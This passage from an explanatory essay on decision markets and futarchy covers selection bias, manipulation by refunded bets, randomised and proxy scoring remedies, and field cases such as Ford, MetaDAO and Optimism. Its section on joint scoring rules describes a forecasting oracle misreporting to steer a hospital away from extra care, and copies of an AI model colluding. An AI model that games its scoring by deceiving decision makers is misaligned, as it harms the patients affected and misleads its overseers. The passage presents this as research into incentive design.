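| Chance of good times, given the decision | 60% | 40% |
| Expected welfare given the decision | 0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 48 = 78 | 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70 |
| Expected welfare if someone imposes the decision | 73 | 75 |

The bull's conditional price is 8 points higher even though the bull does 2 points of harm. A much weaker link between approval and good times would still reverse the ranking, as long as the market approved the bull in more than 52% of good times and fewer than 48% of bad times. This is a serious problem for a measure as broad as national welfare, which fluctuates by far more than most single policies can change it.

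A bailout has the opposite problem. Suppose it costs 2 points in good times but adds 10 in bad times, and the market approves it in 20% of good times and 80% of bad times. Imposing it would raise expected welfare from 75 to 79. But approval is a sign of a coming crisis, so the conditional prices are 67.6 with the bailout and 90 without it, and the market rejects a policy that would help.

The critic also thinks these associations could be arbitrary. If traders believe that markets approve bulls in good times, those with good news about the economy will buy in the "approve" market and make approval more likely, which confirms the belief. If they believe that only desperate countries build bulls, the same process works against approval. Economists call this kind of self-fulfilling outcome a sunspot equilibrium.

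### What the bull needs in order to win

The calculation assumes that the market approves the bull in 60% of good times and 40% of bad times, but in a binding market the prices determine those shares. If the prices close at 78 and 70 whatever the state of the economy, the market always approves the bull, so approval carries no information about the economy. For approval to be more common in good times, closing prices must differ between good times and bad, which means traders must be learning about the economy as they trade. This is the same sequence Hanson describes, except that the information arrives through other people's bids.

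Suppose instead that trading has pooled everything people know by the close, and everyone knows whether times are good. They then compare 98 with 100 in good times, or 48 with 50 in bad times, and the bull is the worse choice either way. The critic accepts that the bias shrinks when everyone is well informed, but replies that a country in that position hardly needs a market. This reply is strong against early prices but weaker against closing prices, because the market's purpose is to bring people with scattered information to agreement, and they may have reached it by the close.

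The argument still applies in another form, because no outcome ever tests the price of the losing option. Suppose rejecting a bill would lead to expected welfare of 75, but everyone expects approval and believes that only terrible economic news could lead to rejection. "Approve" might then trade at 73 and "reject" at 60. The market approves the bill and the exchange refunds every bet on rejection, so nobody finds out that rejection would have been better.

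A trader who sees the mistake gains nothing from a small purchase of "reject" contracts, since the exchange will refund it. But if she buys enough to push the price just past 73, the market rejects the bull, and contracts that cost her between 60 and about 73 are worth 75 on average. Her own purchases cause this rejection, so it isn't a sign of bad times. The critic's argument that anyone who bets on causal effects alone would lose money, because bets on rejection go ahead mostly in bad times, applies when other people's news causes the rejection. She needs enough money to move the price past 73, and she has to be confident that the sellers know nothing about the economy that she doesn't.

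The critic also gives a reason traders might want to maintain such beliefs. Someone who learns that hard times are coming would normally have to bet on low welfare in both markets, and one of the bets would be refunded. If hard times usually lead to rejection, she can put all her money in the "reject" market. But an ordinary market on national welfare would let her bet on hard times directly, with no refunds, as would a joint market in all four combinations of decision and outcome. Running either market would remove most of this motive.

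The critic makes an exception for blockchain organisations. The value of their tokens depends largely on confidence, so if approving a showy project persuades people to buy, the approval causes the price to rise.

Nobody has tested whether traders would come to share beliefs like the one about the bull. Hanson writes in *Decision Selection Bias* that theory is of limited use for behaviour this complex, and that he hopes to run laboratory experiments to find robust ways of turning a history of conditional prices into a decision.

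## Paying forecasters when only one option is tried

Even when nothing confounds a decision, a decision market can score forecasts only for the option that is chosen. If a health board closes the schools, nobody learns how many patients there would have been with the schools open. The exchange therefore refunds the bets about open schools, which gives traders a way to profit from a worse decision.

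### Talking down the better option

Suppose the board is choosing between two vaccination campaigns, A and B, and will run whichever has the higher price when trading closes. Current prices put A's chance of reaching its target at 40% and B's at 85%. One trader knows that B's price is right but that A's real chance is 80%. The market pays by the logarithmic rule, so a trader who moves the probability of the eventual result from r to r′ earns ln(r′/r).

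If she corrects A to 80% and leaves B alone, the board runs B, the exchange cancels all bets on A, and she earns nothing. If she also pushes B down to 79%, the board runs A, and she can expect

0.8 ln(0.80/0.40) + 0.2 ln(0.20/0.60) = 0.335,

or $335 in a market with b = 1,000. The board now has an 80% chance of success instead of 85%.

*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that what people do in a cancelled market has no financial effect on them, so her trades against B cost her nothing. She does take a risk before the close, because someone may push B back up to 85%, and if the board then runs B, she loses 0.012 on average. But she stands to gain 0.335, so the attempt is worthwhile if it has more than about a 3% chance of working. The last person to trade before the close doesn't take this risk.

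A trader can even profit from a mistake she could have prevented. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of an energy company that is about to invest in solar power because the market gives it a 2/3 chance of a profit, against 2/5 for wind. A trader knows that solar's real chance is only 1/3. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company switches to wind and she earns nothing. She does better by also claiming that wind has no chance. The company then invests in solar, and she gets paid for having predicted that it would probably lose money.

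A lone forecaster has a similar motive. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecaster's expected penalty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the outcome, and it shrinks as the outcome becomes more certain. Someone forecasting an ordinary event can't change p, but someone whose forecasts determine a decision can steer it towards the more predictable option. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson 2025) describes a hospital that must decide whether to give certain patients extra care, which would reduce their death rate from 90% to 20%. If an oracle forecasts both figures honestly, the hospital provides the care and the oracle's expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the oracle instead claims that more than 90% would die even with extra care, the hospital withholds the care. The oracle is then scored only on its accurate forecast of 90% for patients without extra care, so its expected penalty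 falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first analysed this problem in 2010. They proved that if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can give every trader in a decision market a reason to be honest. They also showed that with a single forecaster, no symmetric scoring rule guarantees that the decision maker will choose the best option. A symmetric rule rewards accuracy without treating some outcomes as better than others.

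### Giving every option a chance

The remedy in Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, is to let a lottery make the final choice. The lottery can strongly favour the option with the best forecast, but every option must keep some chance. The board then divides each forecaster's score by the chance that the lottery gave to the option it picked. If φₐ is the chance of option a and sₐ is the ordinary score for the forecast about it, the expected payment is

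Σₐ φₐ × (1/φₐ) × E[sₐ] = Σₐ E[sₐ].

The chances cancel, so forecasters expect the same payment as if the board could try every option and score every forecast. They can still influence the choice, but they gain nothing by it. Suppose the board runs the campaign with the higher price 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time:

| | Trader is honest about both | Trader also talks B down to 79% |
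|---|---|---|
| Chance that the board runs A | 10% | 90% |
| Expected score on A if the board runs it | 0.335 / 0.1 = 3.35 | 0.335 / 0.9 = 0.37 |
| Contribution of A to expected pay | 0.335 | 0.335 |
| Contribution of B to expected pay | 0 | −0.012 |
| Expected pay | 0.335 | 0.323 |

Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students who know that some questions are more likely to be marked will neglect the others. But they have reason to work equally hard on every question if any of them might be marked and the assistant divides the mark for the chosen question by the chance of choosing it.

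The lottery must give every option some chance of being selected. Suppose two experts disagree only about an option that has no chance. Both would expect the same payment from any given report, so no formula can give each of them a reason to report their own belief. Dynomight's theorem about payment formulas relies on a similar pair of traders.

Dividing scores by the chance that the option was chosen also corrects for confounders. Suppose the government that locks down in 90% of severe epidemics and 10% of mild ones does so by drawing lots with those chances. In 100 futures, half of them severe, it locks down in 45 severe epidemics and 5 mild ones. Dividing the scores by 0.9 in the severe epidemics and by 0.1 in the mild ones makes each group count as 50. The forecast that earns the most is then the interventional answer of 42 deaths, the average of 70 and 14. Without the division, it would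 be 64.4. The correction works only if the government divides by the chance it actually used, given everything it knew.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested both kinds of decision rule on simulated agents that learned from their payments. A decision maker had to pick an urn of the right type from two urns, and each agent had some private evidence about them. When the decision maker chose by lottery, the agents quickly learned to report accurately, and the group learned as efficiently as a single agent that had all the evidence. When the decision maker picked the urn with the best forecast, the agents learned to manipulate the reports, but the choices were often still surprisingly good.

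### What a 1% chance costs

If the lottery gives campaign A a 1% chance of being chosen, the board has to multiply scores on A by 100. In a market with b = 1,000, a trader who corrects A's probability of success from 40% to 80% gains $69,315 if the board runs A and it succeeds, and loses $109,861 if the board runs A and it fails. On average, she still makes $335.

In Wang and Pfeiffer's version for ordinary trading, she buys contracts instead. A contract on an option with a 1% chance of being tried pays $100 rather than $1, and there are no refunds. The same correction costs her $1,099 for 1,792 contracts. She loses all of it in 99.2% of cases and receives about $179,000 in the other 0.8%, so her average gain is again $335. This version avoids the need to collect a debt of $109,861 from her. However, the theory assumes that forecasters care only about their average winnings, and many people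 would turn down a bet that almost always loses.

The sponsor's risk grows too. With b = 1,000, the maximum loss on a yes-or-no market that starts at 50% rises from $693 to $69,315 if the option has a 1% chance of being tried. As that chance approaches zero, the possible loss grows without limit. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) suggests insurance that passes this risk to a third party.

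Chen and colleagues calculate the smallest chance a board with a fixed budget can afford to give an option by dividing the largest payment the board might owe, before scaling, by the budget. If that payment is $693 and the budget is $10,000, the smallest chance is 6.9%. A board choosing between two campaigns would then run the worse one about 7% of the time. If it had ten options, and traders ended up nearly certain about each of them, it would have to give the nine losing options a combined chance of 62%, leaving 38% for the favourite.

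The board doesn't have to fix the chances in advance, as long as forecasters trust that every option will have some chance of being picked. But they may not believe this. Chen and colleagues admit it is "simply not credible" that a manager would risk hiring the slower of two developers to keep the forecasters honest. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices, and that an AI system trained this way would need enormous amounts of data to learn from options the lottery rarely picks.

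### Paying for good results

A board that always wants to take the best option can pay an expert for a good recommendation instead. Chen and colleagues propose giving the expert a share of the profit. If the expert receives $100 when the campaign reaches its target, recommending B is worth $85 to her, compared with $80 for A. The decision scoring rules that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published in 2020 also reward the expert in proportion to how well the decision turns out.

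One formula can reward the recommendation and the forecast together. Suppose the expert names a campaign and gives it probability x. She receives 2x − x² if it succeeds and pays x² if it fails. If its real chance is p, she expects

p(2x − x²) − (1 − p)x² = p² − (x − p)².

She does best by setting x = p, which gives her an expected payment of p², so a better campaign earns her more. She expects 0.7225 from recommending B and 0.64 from recommending A, so she recommends B and honestly gives it an 85% chance. This rule avoids Othman and Sandholm's result for lone forecasters because it isn't symmetric and treats success as better than failure. The same formula would lead the hospital's oracle to recommend extra care, provided that survival counts as success. The board still gets no forecasts for the options the expert doesn't recommend, and Chen and colleagues leave open how to pay several experts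 who disagree.

The larger drawback is that the board must be able to measure everything it wants. Hudson notes that this is often difficult, and that the payment can go wrong if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or can report. Paying this way also loses much of the protection the factual-only filter was meant to provide, because the board asks an oracle for a recommendation and gives it a stake in the result.

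Experts may also care about a decision for reasons of their own. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier 2011) gives the example of a mayor choosing between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall, where the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the chance of rain is at least 40%, the forecaster gets $200 for a rental, and the quadratic penalty is multiplied by $1,000. Even if she is certain that it will stay dry, announcing 40% costs her 1,000 × 0.4² = $160, which is less than the $200 she gains.

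Boutilier's compensation rule deducts the expert's private benefit from her pay. If the mayor deducts $200 whenever he rents the hall, her stake in the decision disappears and the scoring rule works as usual. But he has to know how large her stake is. If it is $250 rather than $200, she still gains $50 from the booking and will exaggerate when she believes the chance of rain is between about 18% and 40%. Boutilier proves limits on the damage such errors can do.

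This problem differs from that of the missing observation, because everyone can see whether it rains no matter where the mayor holds the ceremony. A board with self-interested experts and untested options would have to solve both problems.

### Scoring forecasts against a proxy

Another approach is to score forecasts against something that everyone will be able to observe whichever option the board takes. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, imagine a company that can launch only one of two product lines and has some noisy evidence of its own. Say it has privately tested both products, with a test that gives the right answer two times out of three. It asks the experts to forecast the test results, not the sales. If an expert thinks a product has probability p of succeeding, the chance of a positive test is

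(2/3)p + (1/3)(1 − p) = (1 + p)/3.

An expert who believes the probability is 80% will therefore forecast a 60% chance of a positive test, and one who believes it is 85% will forecast 61.7%. The company can convert these forecasts back into the experts' beliefs, combine them with its own results and launch the better product without a lottery. It can score all the forecasts, including those for the product it rejects.

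A company with no evidence of its own can pay one expert a share of the profit to reveal what they know, and ask the others to forecast what that expert will reveal. Or it can set two experts apart, reward them for agreeing with each other, and penalize them if they give the same answers regardless of the evidence. In simulations of the basic version, the agents learned to perform about as well as a statistical model that had all of their information.

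When the proxy comes from one or two of the experts, they must not collude with each other or with the forecasters. In all three versions, the proxy and the forecasters' evidence must also be related only through the product's real quality. If both rest on the same misleading customer survey, the experts earn money by predicting the misleading result. A weak proxy also weakens the incentive. With this test, forecasts differ by only a third as much as the beliefs behind them, so under the quadratic rule an expert earns only a ninth as much for correcting an error.

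On 30 January 2026, Hanson added a note to *Decision Selection Bias* that Scott Alexander thinks he has a solution to the bias. He presumably meant the second pair of markets Alexander had proposed in *Mantic Monday* earlier that month, in which people bet on what the first pair's conditional prices will be on election eve. Those prices are also proxies, since they will exist whoever wins. But the first pair of markets still have no outcome to observe for the losing candidate, so the exchange refunds all bets on that candidate. In Alexander's example, the Republican wins 90% of the time if someone strikes oil. A trader who has bet in the second pair on a high price for the Democrat could then push that price up in the first pair on election eve, and the exchange would refund the cost nine times out of ten.

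### Making two forecasters compete

Hudson's solution keeps the symmetric scoring rule but uses at least two predictors. Each receives their own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments always add up to zero. A predictor no longer gains by steering the hospital towards a more predictable outcome, because doing so raises the others' average score by the same amount.

The hospital also needs a suitable decision rule, such as believing the more optimistic predictor about each option and then choosing the option that looks best. Suppose both predictors falsely claim that 95% of patients would die with extra care. If one switches to the honest figure of 20%, the hospital provides the care. The honest predictor's expected penalty is 0.16 and the rival's is 0.16 + 0.75² = 0.72, so the honest predictor wins by 0.56. If a predictor instead exaggerates the benefits of a bad option,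 the hospital tries it and an honest rival wins. Hudson proves that the decision maker gets the best option whenever no predictor can gain by changing their own forecasts, and that only a zero-sum payment can achieve this.

Predictors can still be somewhat inaccurate about rejected options. To prevent that, the hospital could always try an option the predictors disagree about, if there is one. But then even a tiny error in one forecast could lead the hospital to choose a bad option.

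The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. If they don't, the original manipulation can return. In the vaccination example, suppose both predictors know that B has an 85% chance, but only one knows that A has an 80% chance and the other puts it at 40%. If the informed predictor reports honestly, the board runs B and both score zero. If she claims 86% for A, the board runs A, and her expected lead over her rival under the logarithmic rule is

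0.8 ln(0.86/0.40) + 0.2 ln(0.14/0.60) = 0.32.

This matters less for two copies of the same AI model than for human experts, who are useful partly because they know different things. Copies can't raise their total score by colluding, but they might have the same goals, and they could still collude if they both wanted a particular decision.

Hudson trained AI models with this payment in a simple simulated environment. Their forecasts became more accurate, the decisions improved, and the models did not learn to manipulate even where the environment rewarded it. Competition also removed manipulation that models had already learned, and did so faster and more thoroughly than taking away the reward for it. When there are many options, Hudson suggests having the predictors compare one half of them with the other, then repeating this with the half the decision maker prefers. Ten rounds would reduce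 1,024 options to one.

### Rejecting a few proposals at random

Hanson has suggested simpler kinds of randomisation, mainly to deal with decision selection bias. In one, the decision maker rolls two dice and, if both show a one, flips a coin to decide whether to change policy. Traders bet on what will happen if the coin is flipped. Bets on each option count only once in 72 times, but the price of each option reflects its effects.

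Adopting policies at random can be very expensive, so Hanson would instead have a futarchy randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a proposal, though estimates of what happens with it could still be biased. A reader asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the rejection being random, and the bronze bull example suggests they would. The market approved the bull in 60% of good times and 40% of bad times, and the price for rejecting it was 70 when the true figure was 75. Randomly rejecting 5% of approved bulls raises that price only to 70.5, because most rejections still come from the market.

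If bets on rejection instead count only when the rejection is random, their price is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80, compared with 78 for approval. Both prices describe occasions when the market favored approving the bull, so the 2-point difference is how much the bull actually lowers the expected outcome.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* disputes the claim that rejecting a proposal always does little harm. For example, rejecting a stimulus in a recession amounts to adopting a harsh economic policy. If a futarchy also adopted some policies at random, every interest group would try to get its proposals onto the agenda in the hope that they would be picked.

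The same critic gives a formula for why a little randomness hardly helps. Let a be the probability that the market approves a policy in good times, and 1 − a the probability in bad times. If a coin flip replaces the market's decision in a fraction ε of cases, the probability in good times becomes

a′ = (1 − ε)a + ε/2, so that 2a′ − 1 = (1 − ε)(2a − 1).

The link between approval and good times, measured by 2a − 1, shrinks only by the fraction ε. For the bull, a is 0.6. Deciding 5% of cases by coin flip reduces its false advantage from 8 points to 7.5. To remove the advantage, the country would have to decide at least 80% of cases this way.

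This is a strong objection to randomising without changing the payments, but it does not apply if the exchange also divides each bet by the selected option's chance of selection, as Chen and colleagues propose. With ε at 5%, the option the market prefers has a 97.5% chance and the other has 2.5%, so the exchange would multiply bets by 40 whenever the other option was selected. Good and bad times would then count equally for each option, and the prices would be the correct 73 and 75.

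### Settling one market in a hundred

A decision maker can also refund all bets except those on decisions made at random, instead of multiplying some bets. In 2022, Dynomight suggested collecting proposals for a hundred experiments and letting people bet on all of them. The organiser would run a random 5% exactly as written, refund the bets on the rest, and use the forecasts to decide what else to do. Since only bets on randomly chosen experiments count, the prices should give the interventional reading, P(Y | do(A)). This works only for decisions that the organiser controls, so a company could use it for its own choices but not for a competitor's decision to sue it.

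Rare settlement makes it harder to reward traders. If a market has a 1 in 1,000 chance of settling, a sponsor who wants to offer an average of $10,000 for information has to put up $10 million. The sponsor could buy insurance for slightly more than $10,000, or run 1,000 markets and settle one chosen at random. With 1,000 markets, traders can also use the same money in all of them, because they will get it back from 999. They still have to leave the money there until the draw, and they may want extra pay for risking a large but unlikely loss.

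The critic's second objection is that rare settlement makes manipulation cheap. Two companies, Pork, Inc. and Honest Little Guy, are competing for a government contract. Honest Little Guy would do the better job, but Pork has more money. Bets count in a fraction ε of cases, when a coin flip awards the contract. Otherwise, officials give it to the company with the higher price with probability α. If winning the contract is worth B to Pork, and Pork loses L whenever its bets count, its expected gain from keeping its own price higher is

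(1 − ε)αB − εL/2.

The loss term has a 2 because Pork's bets count only if the coin also favours Pork. It breaks even at

L = 2(1 − ε)αB / ε.

With ε at 1% and α at 80%, this is 158 times the value of the contract, so Pork could risk $158 million to win a contract worth $1 million. If its bets always counted when it won, it could not afford to lose more than the $1 million.

Traders with no stake in the contract can ignore what officials do with the prices, because their bets count only when a coin decides. So the critic's other objection, that the old bias returns because traders must allow for officials acting on the prices, doesn't apply to them. The danger comes from people like Pork's owners, who care about the decision itself and whom Chen and colleagues exclude from their model.

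Pork's expected losses are other traders' expected gains. If it risks the full $158 million, those who bet against it can expect to make a total of about $792,000. But they would collect only once in 200 markets, and they would need about as much money as Pork to keep the prices accurate. If the government settled one of 100 markets at random, traders could use the same money against manipulators in all of them. That would help large trading firms that follow many contracts, but not an engineer who knows only that Pork's bridges are badly built.

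## How conditional forecasts have performed in practice

Testing whether conditional forecasts give good causal advice requires observing the results of more options than the one the decision maker picked. Hardly any tests so far have done this. Ford tried every option its employees bet on, and in a market on scientific studies, two options drawn at random were tried. In the other markets, nobody saw what the rejected options would have achieved. Randomised experiments provide that comparison, and researchers have used them to test AI models' forecasts.

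### Ford's markets on car features

In 2010 Ford invited employees in marketing, engineering and vehicle design to bet on possible car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner. Each contract paid out if enough people in a focus group wanted the feature at a stated price. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) covers the first 15 days of trading, with 48 markets and 5,996 trades.

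Ford showed every feature to a focus group whatever its market price, so it never called off a bet. Traders could not profit by keeping a feature from being tested, and the test was not limited to promising features. Ford wanted the forecasts because focus groups are small and expensive, and it planned to combine each group's result with the market's prediction to reduce some of the noise.

Employees traded the contracts at prices that averaged about 11 cents above what they turned out to be worth. Contracts priced above 70 cents were about right, and most of the error was in those priced lower. Contracts on features with mixed support among employees traded at around 50 cents, but those features seem never to have won over a focus group.

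The automated market maker opened every market at 50 cents, and the first few trades were very close to that price. But too little trading probably doesn't explain the overpricing, which was still there after the hundredth trade and in markets where many people had both bought and sold. Ford's markets on weekly car sales used the same software and had no such problem.

Employees may also have been too optimistic about their company's ideas or preferred buying to selling. The data cannot separate these explanations, because anyone who liked a feature had to buy. In the abstract of the version of the paper published two years later, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) mention an optimism bias only at Google, whose markets they had also studied.

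Traders' inexperience is a third possible explanation. Biases at Google and in Ford's sales markets faded over time, as better traders stayed and worse ones left. However, markets at the materials company Koch Industries were accurate from the start, and they offered no prizes except recognition. Ford changed the rules of its feature markets after two weeks, so nobody can check whether they would have improved under the original rules.

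This kind of error matters more for some decisions than others. If Ford only wanted the three most promising features, it could still have picked the three with the highest prices. But a company choosing between a new idea overpriced at 50 cents and a familiar one correctly priced at 40 would pick the new idea, even if it had almost no chance of success. Focus groups are also only a stand-in for customers. Ford said in 2011 that it had dropped the vacuum cleaner and a bicycle carrier because of the trading, so nobody found out how either would have sold.

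Google's markets show where such optimism may come from. Contracts on finishing projects on time cost about 24 cents too much, after allowing for other biases, and people working on a project were more likely than others to bet on its success. A company that asks what will happen if it adopts a plan should expect the plan's team to overrate it. The corporate markets did better on plain forecasts. Ford's sales markets had a squared error 25% lower than the company expert's, although with only 78 forecasts the difference could be due to chance.

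Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management closed or restricted a prediction market after it predicted trouble for a project.

### Choosing which experiments to repeat

The best test of a decision market with proper incentives comes from social science. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues gave 162 researchers $50 each to bet on whether the findings of 41 published experiments would replicate. A finding counted as replicated if a new run of the experiment produced a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

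The organisers announced in advance that they would repeat the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the remaining 17. They also multiplied payoffs by the inverse of a study's chance of selection, as Chen and colleagues had recommended, so bets on the middle 17 paid 8.5 times as much if the study was selected. Because no study had less than a 2 in 17 chance, the organisers avoided the 100-fold multiplier that a 1% chance would require.

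| Group | Studies repeated | Findings that replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Highest prices | 12 | 10 |
| Drawn at random | 2 | 0 |
| Lowest prices | 12 | 4 |

The prices contained information, but 12 studies per group is a small sample. The difference between the top and bottom groups has a p-value of 0.036, which the researchers call "suggestive" because they had set a stricter threshold of 0.005.

It is less clear that the forecasters needed a market. They had filled in a survey before trading, and their average answers ranked the studies in almost the same order as the market did. The average squared error was 0.188 for the market and 0.202 for the survey, a difference that could easily be chance. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so most of the improvement over guessing came from asking knowledgeable people, and trading added little.

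The result also depends on how success is defined. Another common standard counts a replication as a failure if its effect differs significantly from the original one. Six of the 12 high-priced studies failed by this standard, compared with three of the low-priced ones. Original studies with few participants give such imprecise estimates that almost any new result is compatible with them, so large studies are easier to contradict. The traders were not wrong, because they had bet on the first definition, but someone who cared about the second would have got bad advice from their prices.

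Holzmeister and colleagues tested whether traders forecast well when their prices decide which experiments are repeated. Confounding could hardly arise, because repeating an experiment does not influence whether its finding is true. The study therefore did not test whether traders' advice is sound when the decision is itself a sign of how things are going.

### Attempts to distort prices

Laboratory studies of manipulation have produced mixed results. Cowgill and Zitzewitz cite a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, in which traders with a motive to distort prices did not make them less accurate. A 2012 experiment by Lian Jian and Rahul Sami found that the effect of manipulation depends on how closely participants' private information is related.

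Both experiments used ordinary prediction markets, where a manipulator who pushes a price the wrong way loses money to those who push it back. In a decision market, a trader who drives down the price of the better option gets a refund if the manipulation succeeds. Evidence that manipulators lose money in prediction markets therefore gives little reason to expect the same in decision markets.

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi placed bets in a random direction in 817 markets on the prediction site Manifold and followed the prices. The effects shrank over time but were still visible after 60 days, and markets with more traders were harder to move. The markets used play money and were ordinary rather than conditional. A distortion that lasts two months is still a serious problem for a decision maker who averages prices over a week, because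 a manipulator need not keep spending money to hold the price up.

### Small demonstrations

The rock, paper, scissors match on Manifold was an unusually clean decision problem because the traders' choice could not affect a move Tumbles had already locked in. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, Tumbles also published a coded record of each move so anyone could check it later. Tumbles could bet too, except in the last 12 hours of a round, and so could try to mislead the other traders.

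The traders' 4–3 win provides almost no evidence about their skill. They would win by exactly that score in 16.6% of matches if they had a 60% chance of winning each round, and in 15.6% if they chose their moves at random.

Geodesic, a new AI safety organisation, used conditional markets for a more practical choice. As Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) describes, it had nine proposals for projects in MARS, a research training programme in Cambridge, and wanted to run three. Traders predicted five outcomes for each proposal:

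- a post on the forum LessWrong within six months that gets at least 50 upvotes;
- at least 150 upvotes, if there is a post;
- a research paper within nine months;
- acceptance at a leading machine learning conference, if there is a paper;
- at least ten citations within a year, if there is a paper.

Geodesic averaged the five probabilities and chose the highest-scoring proposal from each of three groups of mentors. Bolton Bailey, who had run the coin experiment, noticed that this rule could favour projects that would probably never finish. For example, suppose project A has an 80% chance of producing a paper, which would then have a 50% chance of acceptance and a 50% chance of ten citations. Project B has a 20% chance of producing a paper, but that paper would be certain to be accepted and to receive ten citations.

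| | Paper | Accepted, if there is a paper | Cited, if there is a paper | Sum used by the rule | Sum of overall chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 80% | 50% | 50% | 180 | 80 + 40 + 40 = 160 |
| Project B | 20% | 100% | 100% | 220 | 20 + 20 + 20 = 60 |

The rule picks B, although A is more likely to achieve each of the three results. Geodesic agreed that this was possible, but thought it unlikely with these projects and preferred a sum that traders could do at a glance. The forecasts in this example are perfectly accurate, so the bad choice comes entirely from how the rule combines them.

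Geodesic cancelled the markets on the six rejected proposals. The citation counts for the other three may not be final until 21 months after the research begins. Even then, they will show only how well the traders predicted those three projects' citations, not whether another proposal would have done better.

Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* attributes part of the gap between the market's forecasts and the results to the way the experiment compared one man's film ratings. He mostly watches films he expects to like, and is more likely to remember and rate those he did like. A film's rank among the films he has rated therefore differs from its rank among all the films he has seen.

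### Organisations governed by token prices

The longest record of binding decisions comes from MetaDAO, a platform on the Solana blockchain. Its customers are DAOs (decentralised autonomous organisations), groups that hold money jointly and carry out decisions through programs on a blockchain. Owning a DAO's tokens is much like owning shares in a company.

Solana Compass' *MetaDAO* describes the procedure. Anyone can write a proposal, which goes live once holders have put enough tokens behind it, by default between 200,000 and 1.5 million. The requirement is only meant to stop spam, and holders can take their tokens back at any time. The project then moves half of its trading pool into two markets, one for the token if the proposal passes and one for the token if it fails. After three days of trading, the program compares the average prices. According to the security firm Neodyme, the market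 with the higher average wins after adjusting for a margin. If the "pass" market wins, the program carries out the proposal.

Any three of six keyholders can remove or cancel proposals when the usual procedure cannot go ahead, according to a filing published by Blockworks.

By MetaDAO's own count, its markets have decided 96 proposals for 14 organisations since November 2023. Galaxy's October 2026 report, *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, puts the total across all such platforms at 22 DAOs and $50.5 million. Trading has also grown. Galaxy's earlier report, *The State of Onchain Futarchy*, put total trading in MetaDAO's markets since May 2024 at $2.26 million. In October 2025, a single proposal attracted almost $880,000 in trading.

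That proposal was to sell $6 million of new MetaDAO tokens to two venture capital firms. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reports that the firms would have paid 30–40% less than the market price, and that the sale would have diluted existing holders by 7–8%. The discount alone would therefore have cost holders between 2% and 3% of the value of their tokens. The sale would have been worthwhile only if the firms brought benefits worth more than that, and the market rejected it.

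This is a sensible decision, but also an easy one, because anyone could calculate most of the effect. It is harder to judge the market on a proposal to hire a developer or change a product. A MetaDAO bet never settles against a later measurement. If a proposal passes, a "pass" token becomes an ordinary token, which its owner can sell at the market price. Someone could check whether the token keeps trading near its "pass" price, but nobody can test the "fail" price of a proposal that passed, so nobody knows how many of the 96 decisions so far were mistakes.

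The token price is also subject to confounding because it responds to everything that affects confidence in the organisation. *Futarchy, Today* (Hajjar, 2024) gives this as one reason to forecast a specific measure instead. Hajjar works at Butter, a company that builds markets of that kind and ran one for the blockchain network Optimism in 2025.

### Optimism's grants

Optimism tested whether traders could allocate grants better than its Grants Council. The traders and the council each chose five projects from the same list of 22, and each winning project received 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens. Optimism measured each project's growth over 84 days in "total value locked", the dollar value of the assets that people had deposited with the project on Optimism's group of networks. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 people made 5,898 trades with play money, after the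 organisers excluded 4,122 suspected bots.

The traders and the council agreed on two projects. The traders' other three picks grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's other three. Almost all of this difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The traders' picks included the two best performers and the worst.

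The forecasts were far too high. Traders predicted that their five picks would grow by a total of about $239 million, but the actual figure was about $31 million. They expected their favourite, Rocket Pool, to gain $59 million, but it stayed at zero. Some people had apparently confused deposits in Rocket Pool itself with deposits of its token elsewhere. Optimism suggests that play money was part of the problem, because nobody lost anything by exaggerating. It also suggests that some projects may have pushed up their own forecasts to win a grant.

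Even perfect forecasts might have led to poor grants, because the traders predicted how much each project would grow if it received one. A successful project may grow just as much without help. Suppose there is one grant and two candidates:

| | Growth without the grant | Growth with the grant | Difference the grant makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large project | $40 million | $41 million | $1 million |
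| Small project | $5 million | $15 million | $10 million |

The contest would fund the large project because it would grow by $41 million with the grant, compared with $15 million for the small one. Total growth would then be $46 million, compared with $55 million if the small project got the money. To find the best use of a grant, traders would have to forecast growth both with and without it. In Optimism's *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, a Grants Council representative made a similar complaint about the actual winner, Beets. The council had marked Beets down for using its tokens inefficiently, but the comparison still counted its growth as a success for the traders.

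Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* tests whether the grants caused any growth by comparing the traders' five picks with the other 17 projects, concentrating on those close to the cutoff. Polynomial came fifth and Silo sixth with nearly identical forecasts, so it was almost a matter of luck which of them the traders funded. The grants seemed to help at first, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for how fast each project had already been growing.

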